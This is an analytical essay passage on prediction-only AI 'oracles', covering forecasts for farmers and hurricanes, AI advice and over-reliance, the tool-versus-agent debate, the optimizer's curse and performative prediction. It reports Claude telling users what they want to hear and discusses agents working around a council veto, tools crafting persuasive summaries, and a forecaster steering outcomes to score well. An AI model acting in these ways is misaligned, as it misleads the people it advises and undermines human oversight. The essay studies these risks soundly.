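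In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, researchers combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from a European forecasting centre, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. The monsoon reached southern India early that year, advanced for about a week and then stalled for almost three weeks. The AI forecast predicted the pause, while most people had expected early rain everywhere. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops because the forecast convinced him that the season would be long enough, and he shared the forecast with his neighbours.

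The designers of these forecasts tried to predict what would change a farmer's plans. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains that farmers in focus groups generally didn't count rain in April or May as the monsoon. The designers excluded those dates because forecasts of such early rain were unlikely to affect what farmers did. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), most earlier public forecasts covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of India. That date is almost no help in predicting when the rain will reach farms elsewhere, so even a perfect forecast of it would have been little use to a farmer in Telangana.

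There is less evidence about what the 38 million farmers did. Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting* cites a survey in which about a quarter reported adjusting their plans. If that is roughly right, the forecasts affected the plans of more than nine million people in one season. But the figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show what farmers would have planted without the messages. The results for profits and food consumption in Telangana don't support an effect as large as the near doubling of farmers' annual incomes that an article on the University of Chicago site credits to early forecasts.

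### Hurricanes

Governments can respond to forecasts on a much larger scale than any farmer. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States from 2005 to 2022. It found that forecasts lead to more spending on protection, and that total damage rises significantly when a forecast underestimates the storm. Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 23 per cent, or an average of $2 billion per hurricane, which far exceeds the annual budget for all federal weather forecasting.

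An earlier version of the study, *The Social Value of Predicting Hurricanes* (2022), found that federal spending before landfall rises exponentially with the forecast wind speed, and also rises when the forecast is more uncertain. NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* explains that more accurate forecasts also let agencies concentrate their resources on the places that need them most.

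The estimate of 23 per cent depends partly on an economic model, because nobody would withhold hurricane warnings from half of Florida as an experiment. It is still good evidence that forecasts change what large institutions do. These agencies probably respond so strongly because responding to storms is their job, and they have money and staff ready. A city council that asks an oracle about a road charge may have no money or staff ready, and it may have promised voters never to introduce the charge.

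### Business advice in Kenya

The Indian and American forecasts each answered a narrow question. People often ask AI systems much broader ones, such as how to improve a business, and the results are more mixed.

Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser built on GPT-4 and available through WhatsApp. The other half received standard business training guides. The adviser answered each question with three to five numbered recommendations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits through repeated surveys.

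*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* detected no average effect from giving entrepreneurs an AI adviser. But those who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and acted on it, but they chose different suggestions. Weaker entrepreneurs tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can easily cost more than they bring in. Stronger entrepreneurs more often chose ones that suited their own business. One worked out how to keep the power on during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

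The GPT-4 adviser chose which actions to suggest, whereas an oracle would only predict the consequences of actions people asked about. A struggling shopkeeper could have asked an oracle how cutting prices by a tenth would affect her profits, and an accurate answer might have stopped her from cutting them. GPT-4 was also much weaker than the models available now. Both differences suggest that a good oracle would do less harm to people in her position.

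However, the shopkeeper would still have to think of the question. An entrepreneur who understands his business might ask about backup power, while one who doesn't might ask only about discounts, and he wouldn't learn about the generator from those answers, even if they were accurate. So an oracle could still help stronger businesses more, even if it made no weaker business worse off.

### Trusting too little and too much

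How far people should follow an answer depends on how accurate it is, so a high rate of following is not a mistake in itself. In the crop example, a farmer who ignores a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time gives up 15 a year on average. If she follows one that is right only 55 per cent of the time, she averages 47.5, which is less than the 50 she would have made with no forecast.

Many people ask AI systems for guidance, and many say they follow it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classifies about half of the messages sent to ChatGPT as requests for information or advice. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a trial with 2,302 people (*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, 2025). Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they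 had followed its advice. This supports premise 2, though some of them may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

Following advice becomes more worrying when people stop comparing it with what they know and want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude to classify the conversations and found that its ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers.

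Researchers looked for AI conversations that could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or leave the AI to make decisions that ought to depend on the user's own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 but more than one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

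In some of the severe cases, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found evidence that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* describes the AI's influence on personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the low rates are consistent with it.

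Users rated conversations with at least moderate potential for these problems positively more often than conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may expose a weakness in training AI systems on short-term approval, but that it could also reflect a robust human desire to defer. If the cause is training, an oracle that wasn't trained to please its users might avoid the problem. But if people want someone else to decide, they may treat even a bare probability as an instruction.

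There is some evidence that training affects how frankly an AI gives advice. Anthropic (2026) studied requests for personal guidance in a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, checking how often Claude was sycophantic, or told people what they wanted to hear instead of being frank. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). After Anthropic changed the training data, the rate in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in the previous version.

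An honest oracle that answers only questions about consequences could still prompt someone to end a marriage, even though it wouldn't flatter her or call her husband a narcissist. She could ask how likely she is to be happily married in five years if she stays, get an answer of 30 per cent, and leave him the same week. The answer doesn't cover how happy she would be if she left, or how much a 30 per cent chance is worth to her. She could ask about her life after leaving, but she would still have to decide how much each outcome matters, and a person in distress may be glad to skip that step.

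### Losing the ability to check

People usually need their own estimate to notice that an answer is wrong. Estimating takes practice, and people who consult an oracle get less of it. They also have less reason to practise as the oracle improves. Someone who checks one answer every working day will find a mistake about once a month if the oracle is wrong once in 20 answers, but only about once every four years if it is wrong once in 1,000. Most people would stop checking long before then, and a new colleague might never learn to check.

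This doesn't always make decisions worse. Suppose an oracle gets 10 per cent of a city's traffic questions wrong, and an experienced engineer catches half of the mistakes, so 5 per cent of the answers mislead the council. If the oracle improves until only 4 per cent of its answers are wrong, and the city no longer employs anyone who can check them, then 4 per cent mislead the council, slightly fewer than before. But the engineer may have been best at catching the biggest mistakes, in which case the ones that remain could do the city more harm.

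Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

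In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot during maths practice and others a version that offered hints designed by teachers (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Both groups did much better in practice than students without AI. On an exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one, while students who had used the hints did about as well as those who had never had AI. An oracle that supplies only final answers resembles the ordinary chatbot, although adults at work usually aren't preparing for an exam.

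AI advice can also teach people. In the Kenyan trial, the stronger entrepreneurs who had the adviser were more likely to mention having learned from it. Losing a skill doesn't always disempower people, either. Sharma and colleagues say it does only when people need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their own values, and they give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, asks how many chatbots give good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves. A study of single conversations can't answer that, because the decline would happen over months or years.

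The loss of skill matters less when people can see whether a prediction came true. Farmers can tell when the rain starts without understanding meteorology. In Telangana, farmers' trust in the forecast rose over the season. Those who had suffered from the floods trusted it slightly more than the others did (7.1 against 6.8 on a ten-point scale), so they don't seem to have blamed it for the floods, which it didn't cover. But people get no such feedback about an option they reject, such as the buses the city never ran. They may discover a mistake in those predictions only if somebody at city hall can still make their own forecast.

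## Can a search through an oracle's answers amount to an agent?

A search through an oracle's answers amounts to an agent if someone sets it up to take the action whose predicted consequences best serve a goal. The oracle itself still has no goal, but the system around it selects actions to bring about a result, as an agent does. This differs from a person asking a few questions and thinking about the answers, and many arrangements fall between the two.

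### The query-and-rank loop

Suppose a city wants to cut traffic by at least a tenth. It could go through these steps:

1. List the possible plans.
2. Ask the oracle for the consequences of each plan.
3. Rank the plans by how well the answers fit the goal.
4. Carry out the plan at the top, see what happens, and start again if necessary.

The oracle might give these answers:

| Plan | Chance that traffic falls by a tenth | Chance that the city makes money |
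|---|---|---|
| Charge drivers to enter the centre | 85% | 90% |
| Buy more buses | 30% | 5% |
| Close the main bridge to cars | 92% | 10% |

The city closes the bridge if the goal in step 3 is less traffic, and charges drivers if the goal is money. The oracle gives the same six answers either way, so whoever chose the goal determines what the city does.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people could turn their non-agentic AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some goal and feeding it the results of each action. They want technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this. One commenter on their paper thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. He wrote that he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

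The loop still differs from an agent whose own goal is to reduce traffic. If the council announces that it will veto any bridge closure, such an agent might look for a way around the veto. An honest oracle would still give the closure a 92 per cent chance of working if the city carried it out.

### Who runs the loop

A mayor who runs the loop herself might think of a dozen plans. She rules out thousands of others without noticing, such as demolishing the hospital to reduce the number of visitors. When the oracle answers, she can reject the top plan for a reason she hadn't thought of before, or decide that traffic wasn't the real problem. The oracle leaves the goal, the options and the final choice to her, although some mayors would gladly hand over the choice too.

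A committee has to agree on more of this in advance. Members who want quieter streets and members who want more revenue would rank the same answers differently, so the oracle could settle their arguments about facts but not about priorities. To save time, they might agree on fixed weights, such as 60 per cent for traffic and 40 per cent for revenue. The ranking is then arithmetic, and the members decide only the weights, the list of plans and whether to accept the result. The official who drafts the list gains a good deal of power, because nobody can choose a plan that isn't on it.

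A program can search far more widely than a person. If the city could adopt or reject each of 20 measures, there would be 1,048,576 possible packages. A person asking about one package a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost nine working years to check them all, while a program sending 1,000 queries a second would finish in under 18 minutes. People would choose the goal and the 20 measures beforehand, and could keep the right to approve the winning package. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends designs that draft a whole plan before doing anything, so that a supervisor can check, cost and approve it.

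A program might do the first three steps and then wait for approval. Karnofsky would have called it a tool, because it only displays its best plan. But *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) would count it as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, generates its own queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even without access to anything outside itself. The label matters less to the city than how often the council rejects the top package. If the council never rejects it, the city gets the same traffic policy as if the program acted alone.

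### Can planning stop short of acting?

Karnofsky's argument for tools, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, starts with Google Maps. A user who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick her, because it isn't trying to maximise anything. Karnofsky's sketch of a more general tool goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user wants, and reports the highest-scoring action. He thought that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate this planning from the step that executes the plan, and that people should expect very capable AI to work as a tool by default.

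That expectation looks wrong in 2026, when the leading companies are mostly building agents. The steps have also become harder to separate. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) reports that research has shifted towards training models to decide for themselves when and how to use other software, while earlier systems relied more on outside instructions. A programmer can't delete the "execute" line from a model that has learned the whole procedure as one skill. But Karnofsky was right that someone can build a system with separate steps. Bengio and colleagues propose one that confines any agency to code people can inspect.

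Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the sketch requires four components nobody knew how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that finds good plans without checking every possibility, and one that explains the result. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner that takes shortcuts will show whichever good plan its shortcuts find, so its design influences the advice.

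He also worried about the component that explains the system's recommendations. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might respond by having the system pick the explanation that gives the user the most accurate beliefs. It would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person, which is much closer to acting as an agent than the phrase "showing someone a plan" suggests.

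Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracles, went further in *Tools versus agents*. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. He expected it to return a very long list of horrible plans, possibly with no good ones and none clearly labelled. Karnofsky's defenders might instead expect a short list on which "kill all humans" appears next to "cure all diseases", so that people can pick the second. A real plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician. People would have to judge it from a summary, so the quality of the summary would be "nearly the entirety of the problem". Comparing several summaries wouldn't solve this, because people wouldn't know what the summaries described.

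He also argued that a tool would favour plans that people won't want to stop, since a plan that people abandon halfway achieves nothing. Whether this is true depends on the exact query. The bridge closure has a 92 per cent chance of working if the city carries it out. If the query is instead about what would happen after the program showed the plan to the council, the closure might score 5 per cent, because the council would probably reject it. A worse plan with a more appealing description could then score highest. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that his sketch doesn't specify which of these the prediction is about. If an oracle only predicts what would happen once a plan is carried out, being persuasive doesn't raise the plan's score.

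Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's objections apply most strongly to a system that invents plans and describes them. The mayor who asks about a road charge doesn't need a summary of it, because she wrote the plan. The objections also apply when a program does the searching and she has to approve a package of measures she didn't think of. Some current AI systems have shown a mild form of the problem by telling users what they want to hear. That is evidence that training on people's reactions can distort advice, though it is far milder than the takeover plots Armstrong had in mind.

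### Would people keep using tools?

Karnofsky argued that most software already works by making suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that people overlook the software that doesn't. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for the driver's approval. He thought that getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little, to be worthwhile.

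The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this an economic argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed while that person stays involved. Human judgement can also become a liability. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. He sees the same pressure to remove people in the American drone programme, which has struggled to hire enough pilots and may be leaving the ones it has to approve decisions without really reviewing them.

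Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which outside sources to consult will learn more than one that is simply given its data. He added that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer. This last point shows that agents can be at least as capable as tools, but not that an agent will hold back when it should.

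Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, drew the opposite conclusion in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He accepted that people would always have an incentive to build something more powerful and less safe than the safe AI they had. Society would therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and he thought oracles were the easiest place to stop. A rule that very capable AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to verify it, whereas a rule about how cautious an agent must be would be vague. He also thought a rogue employee would have more trouble making a dangerous agent from an oracle than from a cautious agent, though probably not much more. If an oracle proved too weak, people could use its advice to build a better one.

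Byrnes added a note in 2022 saying the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. One weakness of his proposal is that the query-and-rank loop needs very little code once the oracle exists. Another is that a company could obey his rule while paying a clerk to type in every instruction that appeared on the screen. The spread of agents doesn't refute Byrnes, since he wasn't predicting that society would stop at oracles, but it makes his proposal harder to adopt because a government would now have to take away products people already use.

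Of these arguments, Gwern's economic one has held up best. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents as "rapidly becoming a practical interface" between requests in ordinary language and what computers do. Gwern's argument about intelligence also has some support. Even the legal research system described earlier, which only outputs answers, has to make many choices as it searches for sources and weighs them.

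The economic pressure to replace oracles with agents is greatest where decisions are fast and frequent and success is easy to measure, as in trading or chess. A city that takes months to consult residents about a road charge would gain almost nothing by saving the few hours officials spend reading the oracle's answers. Gwern himself expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents. Decisions about laws, budgets and wars are therefore among those for which people are most likely to keep using something like an oracle, and an oracle could change a society a great deal through them.

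### Side effects that nobody asked about

The oracle's answers about the bridge could all be true, and closing it could still be a terrible idea. The city asked about traffic and money but not about ambulances, which might have to queue with everyone else on the remaining bridge. An oracle that answers only the stated question need not mention them.

People who choose plans without an oracle miss side effects too, but a wide search can make this much more likely. Suppose 10 of 1,000 packages would badly delay ambulances. A package chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of being one of them. However, closing the busiest roads cuts traffic effectively but also delays ambulances, so ranking the packages only by their effect on traffic might put 5 of those 10 in the top ten. A city that picks at random from the top ten then has a 50 per cent chance of choosing one that badly delays ambulances.

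Route planners may already do something similar. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse in places like Los Angeles. Each driver asked for a fast route and got one, without asking how it would affect the streets along it.

The city could also check every package for its effects on ambulances, shops, air quality and rents, much as builders must often assess a project's environmental impact. This would catch the harms on the checklist, but the search would still favour plans that do well by damaging something not on it. The city could also ask, "What else would change?" The complete answer would be endless, so the oracle would have to choose which changes to mention, and Armstrong's problem with summaries would return. It might be safer to prefer packages that resemble what other cities have tried, since residents there have probably already noticed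 the side effects.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The highest of many estimates also tends to be an overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero across all the options. The top-ranked plan usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its value was overestimated.

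Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The oracle's estimate of each plan is its true value plus an independent error that follows the same distribution, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the plan with the highest estimate scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because values and errors vary equally, half of that score is error on average, and the plan's true value is about 2.3.

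| Number of plans | Estimate for the best-looking plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search is still worthwhile here, because the chosen plan gets better on average as the list gets longer. But the average disappointment also grows, from 1.1 with ten plans to 3.4 with a million.

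The standard correction combines each estimate with what was known about such plans beforehand, which lowers high estimates. In this example, it halves every estimate, so the order stays the same, but the decision may change. If the city already has a plan that it knows is worth 3, it should keep that plan and reject the new one, whose estimate falls from 4.6 to 2.3.

When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the ranking. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their very unreliable labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box marked 60 gets 5 fewer coins than the accurately labeled box contains. In a search for policies, the strangest plans are likely to have the least reliable estimates, because nobody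 has tried anything like them. An uncorrected ranking will tend to put some of them near the top.

Companies face the same problem when they select their most promising results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) describes a correction that reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in real-world evaluations at Meta.

The perfect oracle that Bengio and colleagues have in mind would make this correction itself. It would report 2.3 for the plan in the example, and the city would get 2.3 on average. A real oracle can only approximate this. It might be accurate about the ordinary plans people usually ask about, but too optimistic about some of the odd ones found by searching through a million packages. Its good record on ordinary plans wouldn't reveal the problem. The city would eventually notice if the plans it adopted kept doing worse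 than predicted, but it wouldn't notice when the oracle wrongly rejected good plans.

### How narrow can a useful oracle be?

One way to avoid all these problems is to restrict the questions. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The user chooses the theorem, the AI looks for a proof, and a simple separate program checks each step. A correct checker won't accept an invalid proof, however intelligent or dishonest the AI is. Arbital concludes that people might be able to build such a system safely, but "can't see how to use that capability to save the world".

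A proof checker might change society even if it couldn't save the world, which is a much higher standard. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people could trust machines to design and carry out actions if the machines came with proofs of safety that a computer can check. This could matter a great deal for software, where an engineer can sometimes state precisely what a program must never do. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* replied to the claim that mathematical provers wouldn't help at all. Its author thought only two or three of the listed uses were practical with systems built before the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. Another commenter objected that many of the uses depend on first turning a real problem into exact mathematics, which might itself require superhuman intelligence.

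That objection applies to nearly every question about consequences in public life. An engineer might prove that the software for a road charge never bills the same car twice, but nobody can prove that the charge will reduce traffic, because there are no axioms about what drivers will do. The mayor's question is useful to her because it concerns how people will behave, which is also why no checker can certify the answer.

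However, the danger also depends on how many questions people ask and what they do with the answers. The mayor who asks about a dozen plans of her own gets much of an oracle's benefit without much risk from a wide search. A program that asks about a million packages is far more exposed to overestimates and hidden side effects, even if every query is as harmless as hers. Limiting each user to 50 questions a month would barely affect the mayor but would stop the program almost immediately, unless its owner could spread its questions across 20,000 accounts.

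## What happens when announcing a prediction changes the outcome?

People who hear a prediction about their behaviour can change what they do, so announcing a prediction can make it come true or stop it from coming true. An oracle that ignores this will give wrong answers even if it knows everything else. Social scientists have argued since the 1920s about whether a public forecast of human behaviour can be reliable. Usually at least one forecast stays correct after people have heard it, though it may not be much use to them. In some cases, no forecast stays correct.

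### Bank runs and epidemics

In his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but like most banks it has lent out much of its customers' money and can't repay them all on the same day. A false rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

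An epidemic warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. If health officials announce that hospitals will probably run out of beds in January, people may get vaccinated and cancel their parties, and the hospitals may then have enough beds.

The rumour about the bank and the warning about beds are both performative predictions, which change the probability of what they predict because people react to them. The rumour was self-fulfilling and the warning was self-defeating. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of each. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

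A prediction can change the outcome even if nobody announces it. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver because of his terrible record. The driver realises the agent expects him to crash again, and may drive more carefully as a result.

### A prediction that stays true

A reaction function, written f(p), gives the actual probability of an event once someone has announced the probability p. Suppose the risk that a city's hospitals run out of beds this winter is:

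f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If people think there is no danger, the risk is 80 per cent. Each percentage point of announced risk frightens them into taking precautions that cut the actual risk by 0.6 points.

| Announced risk | Actual risk after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 32% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

An official who calculates the risk without allowing for the public's reaction will announce 80 per cent, and the risk will then fall to 32 per cent. If she corrects her announcement to 32 per cent, people will relax and the risk will rise to 61 per cent. The only announcement that stays true is 50 per cent, which is called a self-consistent prediction, or fixed point. She can find it by setting the announced risk, p, equal to the risk that results from announcing it, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. This gives 1.6p = 0.8, so p = 0.5.

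She could also find it by trial and error if people reacted the same way every time. Her announcements would go 80, 32, 61, 44, 54, 48 and so on, each 60 per cent as far from 50 as the one before.

The 80 per cent figure is the correct probability of a shortage if nobody were worried about one. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that their AI could avoid swaying events such as elections by making predictions as if it had no effect on the world. Under that rule, the AI would answer 80 per cent here, but the actual risk would change once people read the answer.

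A self-consistent prediction doesn't necessarily do the most good. The hospitals would be safest if the official announced that a shortage was certain, because the risk would then fall to 20 per cent. An honest oracle would announce a risk of 50 per cent, and the risk would then be 50 per cent. The official probably couldn't exaggerate for long, though. After a few winters people would notice that the shortages she called certain happened only one time in five, and the reaction function would change.

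Questions about consequences have this problem too. When the mayor asks what would happen if the city charged drivers to enter the centre, she specifies what the city does but not how drivers respond to the answer. If newspapers report an 85 per cent chance that traffic will fall, some commuters may decide that a clear road is worth the charge and keep driving, so the oracle has to allow for them too.

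### When no announcement stays true

Suppose a river may flood a town. If everyone stays, there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will drown, and if everyone leaves, the chance is 10 per cent. The residents all leave if the announced risk is above 50 per cent, and otherwise they all stay.

Any probability the oracle announces in this town will be wrong. If it announces 50 per cent or less, everyone stays home and the risk is 90 per cent. If it announces more than 50 per cent, everyone leaves and the risk is 10 per cent. Measuring the river's height to the millimetre would not solve this, because the announcement itself changes the risk.

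Examples like this seem to support an old argument against social forecasting. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that nobody could forecast the economy using only economic theory and statistics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he thought any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, which made forecasting an economy fundamentally different from forecasting nature.

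Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king who fulfilled a prophecy partly because his parents tried to prevent it. In one of his examples, a forecaster predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe this sell on the third day, so prices fall a day early. He concluded that an exact and detailed calendar of future social events was impossible.

Two papers published in 1954 gave the partly reassuring result that a correct public prediction exists whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement causes only a small change in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied public predictions of prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may join the side that is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or support the side that is behind (the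 underdog effect).

Simon's version of the proof can be drawn in a square. Announced probabilities run along the bottom from 0 to 1, and actual probabilities run up the side. A diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where the two are equal. The reaction function starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal, and the prediction at that point stays true when announced.

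The town has no such prediction because its reaction function jumps from 0.9, above the diagonal, to 0.1, below it, without taking any value in between.

Real towns would usually react more smoothly, since some families leave at the first hint of danger and others wait until water reaches the door. Suppose that residents leave one after another as the announced risk rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and the actual risk falls evenly from 90 to 10 per cent as they go. An announcement of 50 per cent would then be accurate, because half the town would leave and the actual risk would be 50 per cent. The actual risk falls in steps, one for each person who leaves, but in a town of 10,000 people these steps are small and cause only small errors. The risk could still jump sharply if one authority decides for everybody, for example if the mayor orders a full evacuation whenever the announced risk passes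 50 per cent.

The proof is also of limited use because it doesn't explain how to find the prediction. Trial and error fails in the smoother town, because a small change in the announced risk causes a larger change in the actual risk. Announcing 51 per cent would lower the risk to 46 per cent, announcing 46 would raise it to 66, and announcing 66 would lower it to 10. The forecaster would then alternate between 10 and 90 per cent for ever. An oracle would need to know in advance how people would react, which could be harder to learn than how high the river will rise.

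Using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The opposite difficulty is that a reaction function can touch the diagonal more than once, which means that more than one prediction would come true if announced. Heitzig considers this the typical case, and someone or something must then choose which prediction comes true.

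### Two ways to be accurate

Research on this problem resumed in machine learning, where developers now build systems that make millions of separate predictions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and set out a general framework for studying what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a system on data that its own predictions have affected. For instance, a lender that expects a customer to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. If he does, the lender trains its next system on that default.

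They call a system performatively stable if it is the best available one for the data that appear after people react to it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable system if people's reactions are mild enough and the method of grading errors has certain mathematical properties. For a single probability graded by its squared error, the reaction is mild enough if moving the announcement by one point always moves the outcome by less than one. The hospital case meets this condition because the outcome moves by 0.6 points, but the smoother flood town does not, because its outcome moves by four.

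Stability, meaning that a prediction stays true once announced, can be a poor goal, as Merton's bank shows. Suppose that when the announced chance of failure is p, the actual chance is 0.1 + 0.8p. The bank then has a 10 per cent chance of failing if everyone trusts it and a 90 per cent chance if everyone expects it to fail. Only an announcement of 50 per cent stays true, and its average squared error is 0.25. An announcement that the bank will certainly survive is false, but the bank then fails only 10 per cent of the time, so the average squared error is 0.1.

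A false announcement of certain failure would also score 0.1, because it would ruin the bank nine times out of ten. An oracle trained only to minimise squared error would therefore have equal reason to rescue the bank or destroy it, and would score worst by telling the truth. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which guarantees that forecasters score best by reporting what they believe, but only when they can't influence the event.

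Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces error by predicting better under present conditions, from steering, which reduces error by changing conditions to make them easier to predict. They also compare stable systems to echo chambers. For example, if regulators announced a 50 per cent risk for every bank like Merton's, about half would fail, and regulators would see no sign in the records that most could have survived.

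Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that even jumps don't rule out a kind of accuracy if the forecaster can choose announcements partly at random. In the original flood town, an oracle could toss a coin before each of 200 floods to decide whether to announce 50 or 51 per cent. It would announce 50 per cent about 100 times, people would stay at home, and someone would drown in about 90 of those floods. The other 100 or so announcements, of 51 per cent, would empty the town, and someone would drown in about 10. Overall, someone would drown in about half of the floods, very close to the announced percentages.

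This wouldn't reassure residents, because the floods with an announcement of 50 per cent would almost always be deadly. Perdomo's method makes predictions pass a list of tests that someone chooses in advance, and a test that separated 50 from 51 would expose the trick. The method has the advantage that the forecaster can learn from experience, without knowing the reaction function beforehand. But the possible error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. A town might need centuries to have that many floods, though a website can collect that many cases in an afternoon.

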